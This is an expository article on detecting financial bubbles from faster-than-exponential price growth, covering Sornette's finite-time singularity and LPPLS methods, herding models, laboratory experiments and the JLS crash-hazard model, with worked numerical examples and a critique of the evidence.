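# Detecting financial bubbles from faster-than-exponential price growth: the finite-time singularity method and its track record

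## What is faster-than-exponential growth, and why must it end?

In ordinary usage, a financial bubble is a period in which the price of an asset, such as a share or a house, climbs far above what the asset is worth and then falls back. Economists have long disagreed about whether anyone can recognise a bubble while it is under way. Since the 1990s the physicist Didier Sornette, for many years at ETH Zurich, and his colleagues have proposed a test that needs only the price history. They look for growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. If extended forward, such a curve breaks down at a definite date, which they take as the most probable end of the bubble. The best-known version of the method, the log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) model, adds oscillations to the curve.

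Two groups of physicists independently developed the idea and published it in 1996. Sornette, Johansen and Bouchaud presented it in *Stock market crashes, Precursors and Replicas*, and Feigenbaum and Freund in *Discrete Scaling in Stock Markets Before Crashes*. Both groups fitted a formula from earthquake research to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in the run-up to the October 1987 crash.

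### Returns and logarithmic charts

An asset's return over a period, ignoring any income it pays, is the percentage change in its price. A price that rises by the same percentage every year grows exponentially. At 10% a year, a price of 100 rises to 110, then 121, then 133.1. The yearly gain in money grows even though the percentage stays the same, so the line on an ordinary chart bends upward and looks like acceleration.

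A logarithmic chart removes that illusion. Its vertical axis gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 200 to 400. Constant percentage growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. If the line curves upward, the percentage rate is rising, which is called faster-than-exponential, or super-exponential, growth.

The group's favourite illustration is Hong Kong's Hang Seng index. In *Financial Bubbles, Real Estate bubbles, Derivative Bubbles*, Sornette and Woodard (2009) plot the logarithm of the index from 1970 to 2000, with a straight line representing steady growth of 13.8% a year. The index rarely followed the line, rising instead in bursts that curved upward. The plot marks eight peaks, each followed by a drawdown (a fall from a peak to the next trough) of more than 15% in under three weeks. For comparison, American indexes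 fell by roughly 30% in four trading days in October 1987. The plot suggests that faster-than-exponential growth precedes crashes, but Sornette and Woodard chose the eight peaks because crashes followed them, so it cannot show how often the index curved upward without crashing.

Curvature is also harder to establish than it looks on a chart. For the S&P 500 before October 1987, Sornette and colleagues compared a smooth accelerating curve with constant growth of about 30% a year. The error variance of the constant-growth line was only about 1.1 times that of the curve. Most of the improvement they reported came from adding the oscillations to the curve.

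### Two definitions of a bubble

The fundamental value of an asset is what its future income is worth today. For a share, the simplest formula divides the expected annual dividend by the gap between the return investors require and the rate at which they expect the dividend to grow. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, use this formula to show how imprecise such estimates are. With a dividend of 100 and dividend growth of 4%, a share is worth 2,500 if investors require a return of 8%, and 5,000 if they require 6%. Both required returns are plausible, since American shares have returned about 7% a year after inflation over the long run. Yet a market price of 4,000 is 60% too high for an investor who requires 8% and cheap for one who requires 6%.

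A bubble is usually defined as a price well above fundamental value. The economists Karl Case and Robert Shiller add that the cause is the public's expectation of further price rises, which itself holds prices up for a time. The trouble with both definitions is that anyone trying to identify a bubble must first estimate fundamental value.

Sornette's group avoids the estimate. *Diagnostics of Rational Expectation Financial Bubbles with Stochastic Mean-Reverting Termination Times* (2009) defines a bubble as a temporary phase of faster-than-exponential growth that would reach a singularity, a date at which the growth equation stops having a solution, if no crash or other change came first. Economists outside this school do not generally share the definition, and the review *Market bubbles and crashes* (2008) presents it as the definition "according to Sornette and co-workers".

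A price can meet one definition of a bubble without meeting the other. It may stay far above any sensible value for years while growing at a steady rate, or it may accelerate from a level that was too low to begin with. Sornette and Cauwels acknowledge that their method can't show whether an asset is mispriced, only whether its growth can last. Some prices meet both definitions, as the Swiss franc did in 2011. The euro had traded between 1.5 and 1.7 francs for years when the franc began an accelerating climb that took it to about one per euro in August 2011, which made it expensive by its own recent history.

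The newer definition is more useful because fundamental values also grow exponentially, so exponential growth alone cannot separate a bubble from ordinary prosperity. Acceleration seems to be a cleaner signal, but an imperfect one, because fundamental value can accelerate too. If the required return in the dividend formula falls by one percentage point a year, from 8% to 5%, and everything else stays fixed, the value rises from 2,500 to 3,333, then 5,000, then 10,000. Those are gains of 33%, 50% and 100% without any herd buying. This growth is also unsustainable, since the required return cannot keep falling, but when it stops falling, the price has a reason to level off and no particular reason to crash.

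### The growth equation

Ordinary compound growth obeys the equation

dp/dt = r p

where p is the price, dp/dt is the speed at which it changes, and r is the constant growth rate. Now suppose that the growth rate rises with the price, because higher prices attract more buyers. The simplest way to write this is to replace r with r p^d, where d is a positive number that measures how strongly the price feeds back on its own growth. The equation becomes

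dp/dt = r p^(1+d).

To solve it, collect everything that involves p on one side:

p^(−1−d) dp = r dt.

Integrating from time 0, when the price is p0, to time t gives

p^(−d) = p0^(−d) − r d t.

The right-hand side shrinks in a straight line as time passes, and it reaches zero at

t_c = p0^(−d) / (r d).

The left-hand side is 1 divided by a power of the price, so it can reach zero only if the price becomes infinite. The solution, p = p0 (1 − t/t_c)^(−1/d), therefore becomes infinite at the finite date t_c, called the critical time. Ide and Sornette derive the same result in *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* for a population whose growth rate rises with its size.

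For example, if p0 = 1, r = 0.02 a year and d = 1, then t_c is 1/0.02, or 50 years.

| Price | Growth rate at that price | Year reached with feedback | Year reached at a constant 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 25 | 34.7 |
| 4 | 8% | 37.5 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 16% | 43.75 | 104.0 |
| 16 | 32% | 46.9 | 138.6 |

At constant growth, every doubling takes 34.7 years. With feedback, the first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Since 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Sornette and Cauwels give a similar example that ends after 69.3 years. It ends later because they hold the growth rate at 2% until the first doubling is complete and only then raise it to 4%, whereas in the equation the rate rises continuously.

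The date of the singularity follows from the starting price, the initial growth rate and the strength of the feedback. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (Yan, Woodard and Sornette, 2010) explains that mathematicians call this a "movable singularity" for that reason. In the example, raising r from 2% to 2.5% brings the singularity forward from year 50 to year 40, and halving d pushes it back to year 100. Errors in estimating these quantities from noisy prices can therefore shift the predicted date substantially.

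### The form used for prices

An infinite price is an awkward thing to fit to a stock market. The group therefore usually works with a gentler curve for the logarithm of the price:

ln p = A − b (t_c − t)^m, with b positive and m between 0 and 1.

As t approaches t_c the last term vanishes, so ln p arrives at the finite value A. The growth rate is the slope of this curve,

m b (t_c − t)^(m−1),

and because m − 1 is negative, the slope becomes infinite at t_c. The price stops at a definite height, with the curve pointing straight up.

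If m = 0.5 and b = 0.5, with time in years, the growth rate is 0.25 divided by the square root of the time remaining. That is 12.5% a year four years before t_c, 25% one year before and 50% three months before. The remaining rise in price shrinks as the growth rate increases. Three months before t_c, ln p has 0.5 times the square root of 0.25, or 0.25, left to rise, which is about 28% in price. One day before t_c, the growth rate is nearly 480% a year and the remaining rise in price is under 3%.

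The two curves belong to one family, in which the growth rate increases at a speed proportional to some power of itself. In the first equation, that power is the square. With a higher power, the growth is so concentrated in the last moments that the total gain is finite; m = 0.5 corresponds to the cube. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* makes the same distinction, between a singularity in the price itself and a singularity only in its slope.

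### What happens at the singularity

No market follows the curve all the way to t_c, because buyers have limited money and trades take place one after another, so the doubling time cannot shrink to zero. *A Nonlinear Super-Exponential Rational Model of Speculative Financial Bubbles* describes an economic theory, often used with the method, in which the risk of a crash also rises with the price, making a crash increasingly likely before the price can explode. The infinite price at t_c means the equation omits something that will eventually matter. The growth law may describe the earlier years well, but such growth "must" end in the sense that the law cannot hold up to t_c and beyond, and some other behaviour has to replace it.

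The equation does not determine what happens after the faster-than-exponential growth ends. Sornette and Woodard call it a change of regime, which may be a crash, a slow decline or a plateau, and they cite preliminary work in which about a third of bubbles ended smoothly. An upward curve on a logarithmic chart does not prove that a singularity lies ahead, because a price that will level off can follow the same curve early on. *The inverse Cox-Ingersoll-Ross process for parsimonious financial price modeling* (2023) sets out a model whose expected price first grows faster than exponentially, then slows and settles at a steady level without a crash.

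Human population is one example. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of the first kind to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and obtained a singularity on 13 November 2026. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and the formula implied a doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The actual population on 13 November 2026 was a little over 8 billion. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who finds the formula fairly accurate until about 1993. After that, the population grew more slowly than the formula predicted, largely because people chose to have fewer children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*,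 points out that the 1960 paper expected social, biological or ecological limits to take effect.

Growth did accelerate, and the acceleration ended, as it mathematically had to. But growth stopped following the curve more than thirty years before the critical time, without a collapse. The published margin of error on that date was only five and a half years either way.

### Recognising a bubble and dating its end

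The population case shows the difference between two claims that are easy to confuse in finance. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) states them as separate hypotheses. The first is that an observer can diagnose a bubble in real time, before it ends. The second is that the observer can also give a date range for its end, with a stated probability, more reliably than by chance.

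If a bubble is defined as accelerating growth, the claim that accelerating growth indicates a bubble is close to true by definition. It becomes a claim about markets only if what happens after accelerating growth differs from what happens after ordinary growth, for example if drawdowns are larger or more frequent. Testing that means also counting the cases in which prices accelerated and nothing much followed.

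A forecaster may be right that a price is accelerating and still misdate the end by years, because small errors in the estimated growth rate and feedback shift the critical time, t_c, so much. A fair test of the dating also requires predictions recorded in advance, which the founding papers did not have. Feigenbaum and Freund used the actual crash dates as an input to their fits. Sornette and colleagues estimated a critical time within a few days of the 1987 crash, but did so about eight years afterward.

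## How do herding and feedback make a price accelerate?

Positive feedback is a loop in which a price rise causes buying that raises the price further. Such a loop can keep a price growing without making it accelerate. Suppose that trend-followers look at last month's return and buy enough to make this month's return φ times as large:

return this month = φ × return last month.

If φ is 0.5, a 4% rise one month leads to a 2% rise the next, then 1%, and the trend dies out. If φ is 1, the price rises 4% every month for as long as the buying lasts, which is ordinary exponential growth. The growth rate rises only if φ is greater than 1, which means traders respond to each rise by pushing the price up by a larger percentage. With φ = 1.1, the monthly return goes from 4% to 4.4% to 4.84%, and after a year it is about 12.6%.

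A weak feedback loop can look like a strong one for a while. If other buyers add one percentage point to each month's return and φ is only 0.8, monthly returns starting from zero rise to 1%, 1.8%, 2.4% and so on, levelling off at 5%. While returns are rising, the price curves upward on a logarithmic chart, even though the feedback could not sustain itself.

Traders may also respond to the level of the price, as in the growth equation dp/dt = r p^(1+d), which reaches a singularity at a finite date. With feedback from past returns and a constant φ above 1, the growth rate instead rises by the same percentage every month, so it eventually becomes implausibly high but never infinite. Both kinds of growth are super-exponential, and they are hard to tell apart in a few years of noisy prices.

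### Four channels

Sornette's group stresses imitation more than any other mechanism. Yan and colleagues argue that copying others is often sensible, because most people lack the time and information to judge an asset for themselves. If each new buyer persuades others at a constant rate, the number of buyers grows exponentially, and so does the flow of new demand. The copying may start with accurate information. *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (Weng, 2026) simulates investors who receive information late and also react to their neighbours. In the simulation, faster information brings the price to its justified value sooner, but combined with imitation it pushes the price past that value, and the price then reverses.

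Extrapolation means forecasting that recent price changes will continue. It pays for a while. Jegadeesh and Titman found that shares with strong recent returns tended to keep outperforming over the next three to twelve months, although such trends tend to reverse over several years. Profits attract more trend-followers and enrich the existing ones, so φ can rise as a boom goes on. Informed speculators may strengthen this feedback. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed in a 1990 model that they can profit by buying early and so setting off the trend-followers' buying.

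Borrowing has a more mechanical effect. Suppose an investor owns property worth 100, financed with a loan of 80 and 20 of their own money, and a lender will finance up to 80% of any holding. If prices rise 10%, the property is worth 110 and the investor's own stake is 30. At the same lending limit, that stake supports a holding of 150, which is 50% more than before the price rise, so the investor can buy another 40. Sornette and Cauwels describe a related process in the American housing boom, when owners renegotiated their mortgages to extract cash from rising house values. That stalled when prices levelled off in 2006, and a growing number of owners then owed more than their homes were worth. *The Illusion of the Perpetual Money Machine* (2012) attributes at least seven large bubbles to the expansion of debt and credit that began in the early 1980s.

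Dealers who hedge the call options they sell buy shares when the price rises, even if they have no opinion about the price. A call option gives its buyer the right to purchase shares at a fixed price. A dealer who sells a call on 100 shares typically holds some of those shares as protection, perhaps 50 when the share price is near the fixed price. If the share price rises, the buyer becomes more likely to use the option, so the dealer must hold more shares, say 70. The dealer stops buying once the buyer is nearly certain to use the option and the dealer holds all 100 shares. If the share price falls, the dealer sells.

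All four channels eventually run out, the first of people to persuade, the second of trend-followers' money, the third of willing lenders and the fourth of shares to hedge. An observer could measure different things for each, such as loans outstanding or the number of open options, and these differences matter for telling feedback apart from other causes.

### A model with fundamentalists and noise traders

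In *Super-exponential endogenous bubbles in an equilibrium model of rational and noise traders*, Kaizoji, Leiss and colleagues (2011) use an agent-based model to work out the effect of imitation and trend-following. This simulation specifies how each kind of trader behaves and derives the price from their orders. It includes a risky asset that pays a fluctuating dividend, like a fund of internet shares, and a safe asset that pays 2% a year.

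The fundamentalists, whom Kaizoji and colleagues call rational investors, expect the risky asset to earn a constant premium over the safe one, with constant risk. Under a standard assumption about their attitude to risk, their best strategy is to keep a fixed fraction of their wealth in the risky asset, 30% in the simulations. They therefore sell when the price rises and buy when it falls. For example, if an investor has 30 in shares and 70 in the safe asset and the share price doubles, the shares are worth 60 out of a total of 130. Thirty percent of 130 is 39, so the investor sells shares worth 21. These investors are rational only in a narrow sense, because they don't learn from the price history or consider whether a bubble is under way.

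The noise traders ignore dividends and risk. Each of them is either wholly in the risky asset or wholly out of it. An opinion index, s, measures the balance between the two camps:

s = (holders − non-holders) / all noise traders.

It runs from −1, when nobody holds the asset, to 1, when everybody does. The other influence on them is momentum, H, an average of past daily returns that gives most weight to roughly the last 20 trading days. Every day,

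- a noise trader who is out buys with probability ½[p + κ(s + H)];
- a noise trader who is in sells with probability ½[p − κ(s + H)].

The number p sets how often people trade for their own reasons. At the chosen value of 0.2, an uninfluenced trader has a 10% chance of switching on any day and so holds a position for about two weeks. κ measures how strongly other traders' holdings and the price trend influence the decision. If most noise traders already hold the asset, or its price has been rising, noise traders who don't hold it are more likely to buy and those who do are less likely to sell.

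Adding up the expected purchases and sales gives tomorrow's opinion:

expected s tomorrow = (1 + κ − p) s + κH.

Independent trading moves opinion back towards an even split, because when holders are in the majority there are more potential sellers than buyers. Imitation has the opposite effect. A bullish majority shrinks if κ is smaller than p, but if κ is larger, the majority grows and s increases exponentially, by a constant percentage a day. Momentum adds to this growth, but less than imitation does, because H is an average daily return, seldom more than a percent or two, while s can be as large as 1.

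What remains is the price. Every share that noise traders buy must come from the fundamentalists, who sell only because the price has gone up. While opinion is not too lopsided, setting purchases equal to sales gives approximately

ln P(t) − ln P(0) = b [s(t) − s(0)],

where b is about 1.09 if the two groups are equally wealthy, and about 1.4 if the noise traders have twice the fundamentalists' wealth. The logarithm of the price follows the opinion index. Since the index grows exponentially when κ exceeds p, the price grows as the exponential of an exponential.

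For example, suppose κ stays at 0.25, opinion starts at s = 0.05 and momentum plays no part. The opinion index then grows 5% a day, reaching 0.13 after 20 trading days and 0.35 after 40. The price rises about 9% in the first 20 days and about 27% in the next 20, as its daily growth rate climbs from 0.3% to 1.9%. The price accelerates because there are more bullish traders to copy, even though traders' tendency to copy stays the same.

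This path has no finite-time singularity. Opinion cannot go above 1, so the price must stop rising by the time there is nobody left to convert. An analyst who fitted the singular curve to such a rise would still get a critical time, t_c, and might find it useful for estimating when the rise would end. But that date would come from the choice of curve rather than from the market that produced the data.

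In the full simulations, κ wanders randomly around a value just below p and sometimes crosses it. When the two groups began equally wealthy, Kaizoji and colleagues obtained four clear bubbles in 5,000 simulated days (20 trading years), each followed by a crash to roughly the earlier price. This return is expected because the price rises and falls with the opinion index. Noise traders gained more than fundamentalists while prices rose because they held more of the risky asset, and their greater wealth then gave them more influence on the price. Bubbles appeared even when noise traders began with half the fundamentalists' wealth.

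Kaizoji and colleagues compare one of their simulations with an index of shares in 400 internet companies. The index rose from 100 in January 1998 to 1,400 in March 2000, while other American shares rose about 40%, and by March 2001 it had lost the whole gain. They find the two paths strikingly similar, but they judge this by eye, and the model leaves a lot of freedom. They note that longer bubbles are easy to produce by keeping κ above p for longer. The model explains why a spell of strong imitation makes the price accelerate, but not why the spell begins or how long it lasts.

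### What newer models add

In models of this type, imitation usually has to reach a threshold before it has a dramatic effect, which raises the question of why real markets would keep reaching it. *Non-Normal Interactions Create Socio-Economic Bubbles* (Sornette, Lera and colleagues, 2022) proposes a mechanism that can work below that threshold. In the model of Kaizoji and colleagues, every noise trader responds equally to the average of all the others. The newer model places 1,000 noise traders in a network where influence runs mostly one way, from a few leaders to many followers. "Non-normal" is the mathematical term for the matrices that describe such networks. When leaders change their minds, the change passes down through the layers of the network and grows for a time before it dies out, even when imitation is 2% below the threshold.

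With one-way influence, the simulations produced steep price peaks followed by crashes. When the researchers made the same influences mutual, prices looked like an ordinary random walk. In simulations covering 100 years each, average bubble size depended almost entirely on the network's Kreiss constant, which measures how much the network can amplify a disturbance before the disturbance fades.

They also mapped who replied to whom in Reddit discussions of four "meme stocks", shares that became popular with small investors online. For BlackBerry, the two highest peaks in the Kreiss constant coincided with the two main price peaks, in January and June 2021. The structure of the network may have helped drive the price, but the causation could run the other way, with a soaring price attracting newcomers who reply to the most prominent users and so make the network more hierarchical.

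In *Dynamics of Periodic Bubbles and Crashes*, Yoshida (2026) uses one cubic function of momentum to produce both the boom and the crash. The function tilts orders towards buying while momentum is moderate and towards selling once momentum passes a threshold. The switch to selling represents panic in an overheated market. People also trade more often as momentum builds, so volume surges along with the price. The largest bubbles formed when traders had an intermediate memory. With a short memory no trend took hold, and with a very long one momentum reached the panic threshold too early. Yoshida has not estimated the model on market data, so it shows only that the mechanism can work.

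Investors can also move together without copying one another, because they all watch the same market. In Liu, Qiu and Guo (2026), *Collective Criticality through Adaptive Investor-Market Feedback*, each investor responds only to market returns, and returns respond to average sentiment. Optimism sustains itself if investors react strongly enough to returns, and returns react strongly enough to optimism, to overcome each investor's drift back to neutrality. The price's growth rate depends on the level of sentiment, so the price accelerates while optimism spreads and grows at a steady exponential rate once optimism levels off. The price also accelerates in the model of Kaizoji and colleagues, but there the price itself depends on how many people have been converted, so it plateaus when conversion stops.

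Liu and colleagues find patterns consistent with their predictions in a long-running index of American investor sentiment, but they concede that the data do not rule out causes other than feedback.

### Laboratory markets

An experimenter can hold the fundamental value fixed, which no real market allows. Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes (2012), in *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments*, reanalysed an experiment that Hommes and other colleagues had published in 2008. Six groups of six people forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. A fixed rule turned their forecasts into the price:

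price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05.

The 3 is the dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. The fundamental value is 3/0.05, or 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is (60 + 3)/1.05, which is also 60. Participants knew the dividend and the interest rate but not the rule. They could forecast any price from 0 to 1,000, and they earned money for accurate forecasts, not for trading profits.

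The rule allows a steady bubble. If everyone expects the gap between the price and 60 to grow 5% per period, then it does, and all the forecasts come true. Such a bubble is exponential. In four of the six groups people expected faster growth than that, and Hüsler and colleagues asked whether the growth rate was also rising. They fitted the equation

growth rate of the gap = a + b × gap in the previous period.

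If b is zero, growth is exponential. If b is positive, a larger gap grows faster. Their own numerical example shows how long the two can look alike, starting from a gap of 60:

| Period | Gap with constant 10% growth | Gap with feedback | Growth rate with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | – |
| 10 | 156 | 156 | 11% |
| 15 | 251 | 265 | 12% |
| 20 | 404 | 483 | 14% |
| 23 | 537 | 739 | 16% |

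The analysis covered three groups. It excluded three others because one had an erratic price, one had a bubble compatible with steady growth, and one had a bubble too short to test. In all three analysed groups, b was indistinguishable from zero early in the bubble, so an exponential curve fitted just as well. Later b became significantly positive at the 95% level, with acceleration visible from about period 14 in two groups and period 20 in the third. An alternative equation, in which growth depends on the previous growth rate instead of the gap, fitted less well. People therefore seem to have anchored their forecasts on the price more than on its recent rate of increase, and anchoring on price is the kind of feedback that leads to a singularity.

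This is the best evidence that expectations alone can produce acceleration, because there was no news and the fundamental value never moved. But it comes from only three groups, which Hüsler and colleagues chose because they had long bubbles. The many time windows they tested overlap, so they do not count as separate confirmations. More importantly, the experimenters built the feedback from forecasts to prices into the pricing rule. Participants did not need money to buy the asset and could not profit by selling it when it was overpriced. A related experiment that Anufriev and Hommes analysed included a computerised trader that pushed the price towards its fundamental value, and there the price oscillated without long bubbles. Whether acceleration occurs outside the laboratory may depend largely on how much money is available to push prices back towards fundamental value.

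### Expectations in option prices

*Super-exponential growth expectations and the global financial crisis* (Leiss, Nax and Sornette, 2015) looked for rising expectations in a real market. Options on the S&P 500 pay out at different levels of the index, so their prices imply a probability for each future level. Leiss and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate an annualised expected return for 2,311 days between January 2003 and October 2013. They dated the start of the crisis to June 2007 and its end to May 2009, using a statistical procedure that searches for abrupt changes in the data.

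Before the crisis, the implied return rose by about 0.01 percentage points per trading day, and a straight line accounted for 82% of its variation. After the crisis, it rose by 0.003 points a day, and a straight line accounted for only 20%. When the growth rate rises in a straight line, the logarithm of the price follows a parabola, so the price grows super-exponentially but without a singularity. Leiss and colleagues conclude that investors expected this unsustainable growth before the crisis, and that prices did grow this way for a time.

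Option prices do not reveal what investors actually expect, because the probabilities derived from them are "risk-neutral", meaning they would justify the option prices if investors required no reward for bearing risk. By construction, the average index level they imply grows at the safe interest rate, less dividends, however hopeful or gloomy investors are. Leiss and colleagues track the average logarithmic return, which is lower than that growth rate by roughly half the variance. It therefore goes up when interest rates rise or expected volatility falls. A drop in volatility from 20% to 10% a year adds about 1.5 percentage points, even if investors are no more optimistic.

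Short-term American interest rates rose substantially between 2003 and 2007. In their study, Leiss and colleagues observe that the implied return and the yield on three-month Treasury bills moved similarly before the crisis, about three percentage points apart. Because changes in the implied return came a few days before changes in the bill yield, Leiss and colleagues infer that the Federal Reserve was following the markets. But the implied return would also have moved first if option traders had correctly anticipated higher interest rates. The study is at best weak support for the idea that investors were expecting ever faster growth.

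### When fundamentals accelerate

Feedback can make a price accelerate, but an accelerating price does not prove that feedback is present, because fundamental value can accelerate too. This happens when forecasts of dividend growth rise steadily or when the required return falls. For example, if investors learn year by year that a new technology will be more profitable than they had thought, rational revaluation could produce the same price curve as a mania.

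An index's growth can accelerate without herding, even when each of its parts grows at a constant rate. For example, an index might contain old businesses worth 90 that grow 3% a year and new ones worth 10 that grow 30%. The index grows 5.7% a year at first, about 10% after five years and 17% after ten, because the faster-growing part makes up more and more of the total. Its growth rate would level off near 30%, so there would be no critical time.

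Economists have struggled with this ambiguity for decades. In a 2008 survey of statistical bubble tests, cited by Hüsler and colleagues, Refet Gürkaynak concluded that for each paper that finds a bubble, another fits the same data equally well without one.

Several kinds of evidence could distinguish between the explanations. If falling required returns are the cause, they should also raise the prices of other assets with distant payoffs, such as long-term bonds. But the size of the effect depends on growth. In the dividend formula, cutting the required return from 9% to 8% doubles the value of a share whose dividends grow 7% a year and adds only 17% to one whose dividends grow 2%. So the gap between internet shares and other shares in 1999 does not by itself rule out a common cause. The complete reversal by March 2001 is harder to explain this way, because required returns or growth prospects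 would have had to reverse just as sharply.

If better prospects are the cause, the price should move mainly when news about profits arrives, and later profits should justify the move. If feedback is the cause, people buy because the price has risen, without any news. Records of individual accounts, margin loans and option dealers' hedges can show whether they do, and how much their buying grows for a given rise. Both causes probably contribute. Sornette and Cauwels describe bubbles as beginning with a real opportunity, which informed investors buy first and the crowd later, so the useful question is how much of the acceleration each cause explains. Answering it before the rise ends requires data on profits, interest rates and traders' positions, but the singularity method uses only the price.

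## Why would rational investors hold an asset that may crash?

The fundamentalists in the model of Kaizoji and colleagues don't consider whether a bubble is under way. Even investors who do can rationally hold an asset that everyone knows to be overpriced, as long as its price rises fast enough to make up for the risk of a collapse. The economists Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson built a model on this idea in 1982. In each period, their bubble either survives, with a fixed probability, or vanishes. If we ignore interest, a bubble with a 1% chance of vanishing each day has to grow by about 1% on every day that it survives.

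Because the chance of collapse never changes, that bubble grows exponentially. Sornette and Malevergne show in *From Rational Bubbles to Crashes* that a general version of the model produces extreme price changes far more often than real markets do. Doubling the size of a large price change makes it roughly eight times as rare in real markets, but less than twice as rare in the model.

Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette kept the idea that investors are compensated for the risk of a crash, but let that risk vary over time. *Crashes as Critical Points* (2000) sets out their theory, known as the JLS model. The model uses an economic argument to tie the growth of the price to the risk of a crash, and an analogy from physics to give a reason for that risk to rise sharply.

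### From crash risk to price growth

The crash hazard rate, h(t), is the probability per unit of time that a crash happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that a crash removes a fraction k of the price. Over a short interval dt, the price p grows by μ p dt if there is no crash, where μ is the growth rate. With probability h dt there is a crash, which costs k p. The expected change in price is therefore

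μ p dt − k p h dt.

Johansen and colleagues assume that the asset pays no dividend, that interest is zero and that investors care only about average returns. If the expected change were positive, such investors would want to buy without limit, and if it were negative they would want to sell without limit. The market can settle only if the expected change is zero, which gives

μ(t) = k h(t).

For example, if the hazard rate is 1% a day and a crash would cut the price by 20%, the price has to grow 0.2% a day. An investor who holds 100 then has a 1% chance of ending the day with 80 and a 99% chance of ending it with about 100.2, so the average outcome is about 100.

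The growth rate is the slope of the logarithm of the price, so adding it up from a starting date t0 gives

ln[p(t)/p(t0)] = k × (the integral of h from t0 to t).

The more likely a crash becomes, the faster the asset's price must rise, even though bad news about risk usually lowers a price. A bond that promises 100 next year, for example, becomes cheaper when default becomes more likely, which gives a new buyer a higher return. The asset in the JLS model promises no payment, and people hold it only to resell it, so the extra return has to come from faster price growth. Its fundamental value is zero, although p can also stand for the part of a price that exceeds fundamental value. The model also assumes that investors know the future course of h in advance. If they suddenly learned that a crash was more likely than they had thought, the price could drop first and rise faster afterwards.

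In the JLS model, imitation among noise traders raises the risk of a crash, and the rational investors' need for compensation for that risk determines how fast the price grows. The noise traders' orders do not appear in the price equation, whereas in the simulations their purchases pushed the price up directly. Feigenbaum, in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, objects that the theory never explains how the noise traders' behaviour leads to a price that satisfies the zero-return condition.

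### From imitation to crash risk

So far h(t) could follow any path. In the simplest version of the theory, all traders are alike and the hazard rate feeds on itself:

dh/dt = C h^δ,

where C is a positive constant and δ − 1 represents the number of other traders who influence a typical trader. This is the growth equation from the first section with the hazard rate in place of the price, and for δ above 1 it has the same kind of solution:

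h(t) = B (t_c − t)^(−α), with α = 1/(δ − 1).

The hazard rate becomes infinite at t_c, but the price depends on the integral of the hazard rate, which may still be finite. If δ is 2, then α is 1, and each halving of the time left until t_c adds the same amount to the integral. There are infinitely many halvings before t_c, so the integral and the price are both infinite. If δ is 3, then α is 0.5, and each halving adds only about 71% as much as the one before, so the total is finite. For the price to stay finite, δ must therefore exceed 2, which means that a typical trader must follow more than one other trader.

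Putting this hazard rate into the price equation gives

ln p = ln p_c − (kB/m) (t_c − t)^m, with m = 1 − α,

where p_c is the price at t_c if no crash comes first. It is the same curve that the group fits to prices, with A equal to ln p_c and b equal to kB/m. The theory adds a meaning for the parameters. An exponent m of 0.5, for example, corresponds to traders who each follow two others.

A second derivation starts from a network of traders. Each trader has an opinion of +1 or −1, which can stand for buying and selling, and forms it by the rule

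opinion = sign of [K × (sum of neighbours' opinions) + σ × noise].

The noise is a private signal drawn anew each time from a bell curve, K is the strength of imitation, and σ is the strength of independent judgement. If a trader has three bullish neighbours and one bearish one, their opinions add up to 2. When K is 0.5 and σ is 1, the trader turns bearish only if the noise is below −1, which happens 16% of the time. If K is 1 instead, the noise must be below −2, which happens only 2% of the time.

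The same mathematics describes a bar magnet. Its atoms behave like tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours, while heat jostles them out of line. In hot iron they point in all directions. As the iron cools towards a critical temperature, aligned patches grow, until a minute outside influence can turn enormous numbers of atoms at once. Physicists measure this sensitivity by the susceptibility, which becomes infinite at the critical point. For traders on a square grid with four neighbours each, the susceptibility is proportional to

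(K_c − K)^(−7/4),

where K_c is the critical strength of imitation. In this picture, markets are calm when traders disagree, because buy and sell orders cancel out, and they crash when traders agree to sell.

To apply the magnet model to the market, Johansen and colleagues assume that K drifts smoothly towards K_c and reaches it at t_c. They also assume that the hazard rate behaves like the susceptibility, so it follows a power law in the time remaining until t_c. They keep the form of the law but not the grid's exponent of 7/4, because α must be below 1 for the price to stay finite at t_c. On a hierarchical network, where a few traders have many more connections than the rest, the power law also acquires oscillations, which lead to the full seven-parameter curve.

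### Crash sizes and crash dates

The model links the size of a crash to its probability, and a short calculation shows how tightly. Over each brief interval the bubble survives with probability 1 − h dt. Multiplying these probabilities together gives

chance of no crash before t_c = exp(−integral of h).

If the price would rise by a factor F between the starting date and t_c without a crash, the price equation implies that the integral of the hazard rate h over that period is ln F divided by k, the fraction of the price lost in a crash. For example, if the price would rise by a factor of 2.72 (ln F = 1) and a crash would halve it, the integral is 2 and the chance of reaching t_c without a crash is 13.5%. If a crash would take only 20% of the price, the integral is 5 and the chance is below 1%.

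| Rise in price by t_c | Crash takes 20% | Crash takes 30% | Crash takes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13% | 26% | 44% |
| 2 times | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| 2.72 times | 0.7% | 3.6% | 13.5% |

Each percentage is the chance that the bubble reaches t_c without a crash. The chance is lower for smaller crashes because a small loss justifies rapid growth only if the crash is very likely. The group's own papers are sometimes unclear about this chance. Johansen and Sornette, in *Critical Crashes*, write it as 1 minus the integral of h, which is approximately right when the integral is small but gives −1 when the integral is 2. The philosophers Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall (2017), in *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?*, point out that the integral can exceed 1 and so cannot be a probability. The integral is the expected number of crashes over the period if crashes could repeat.

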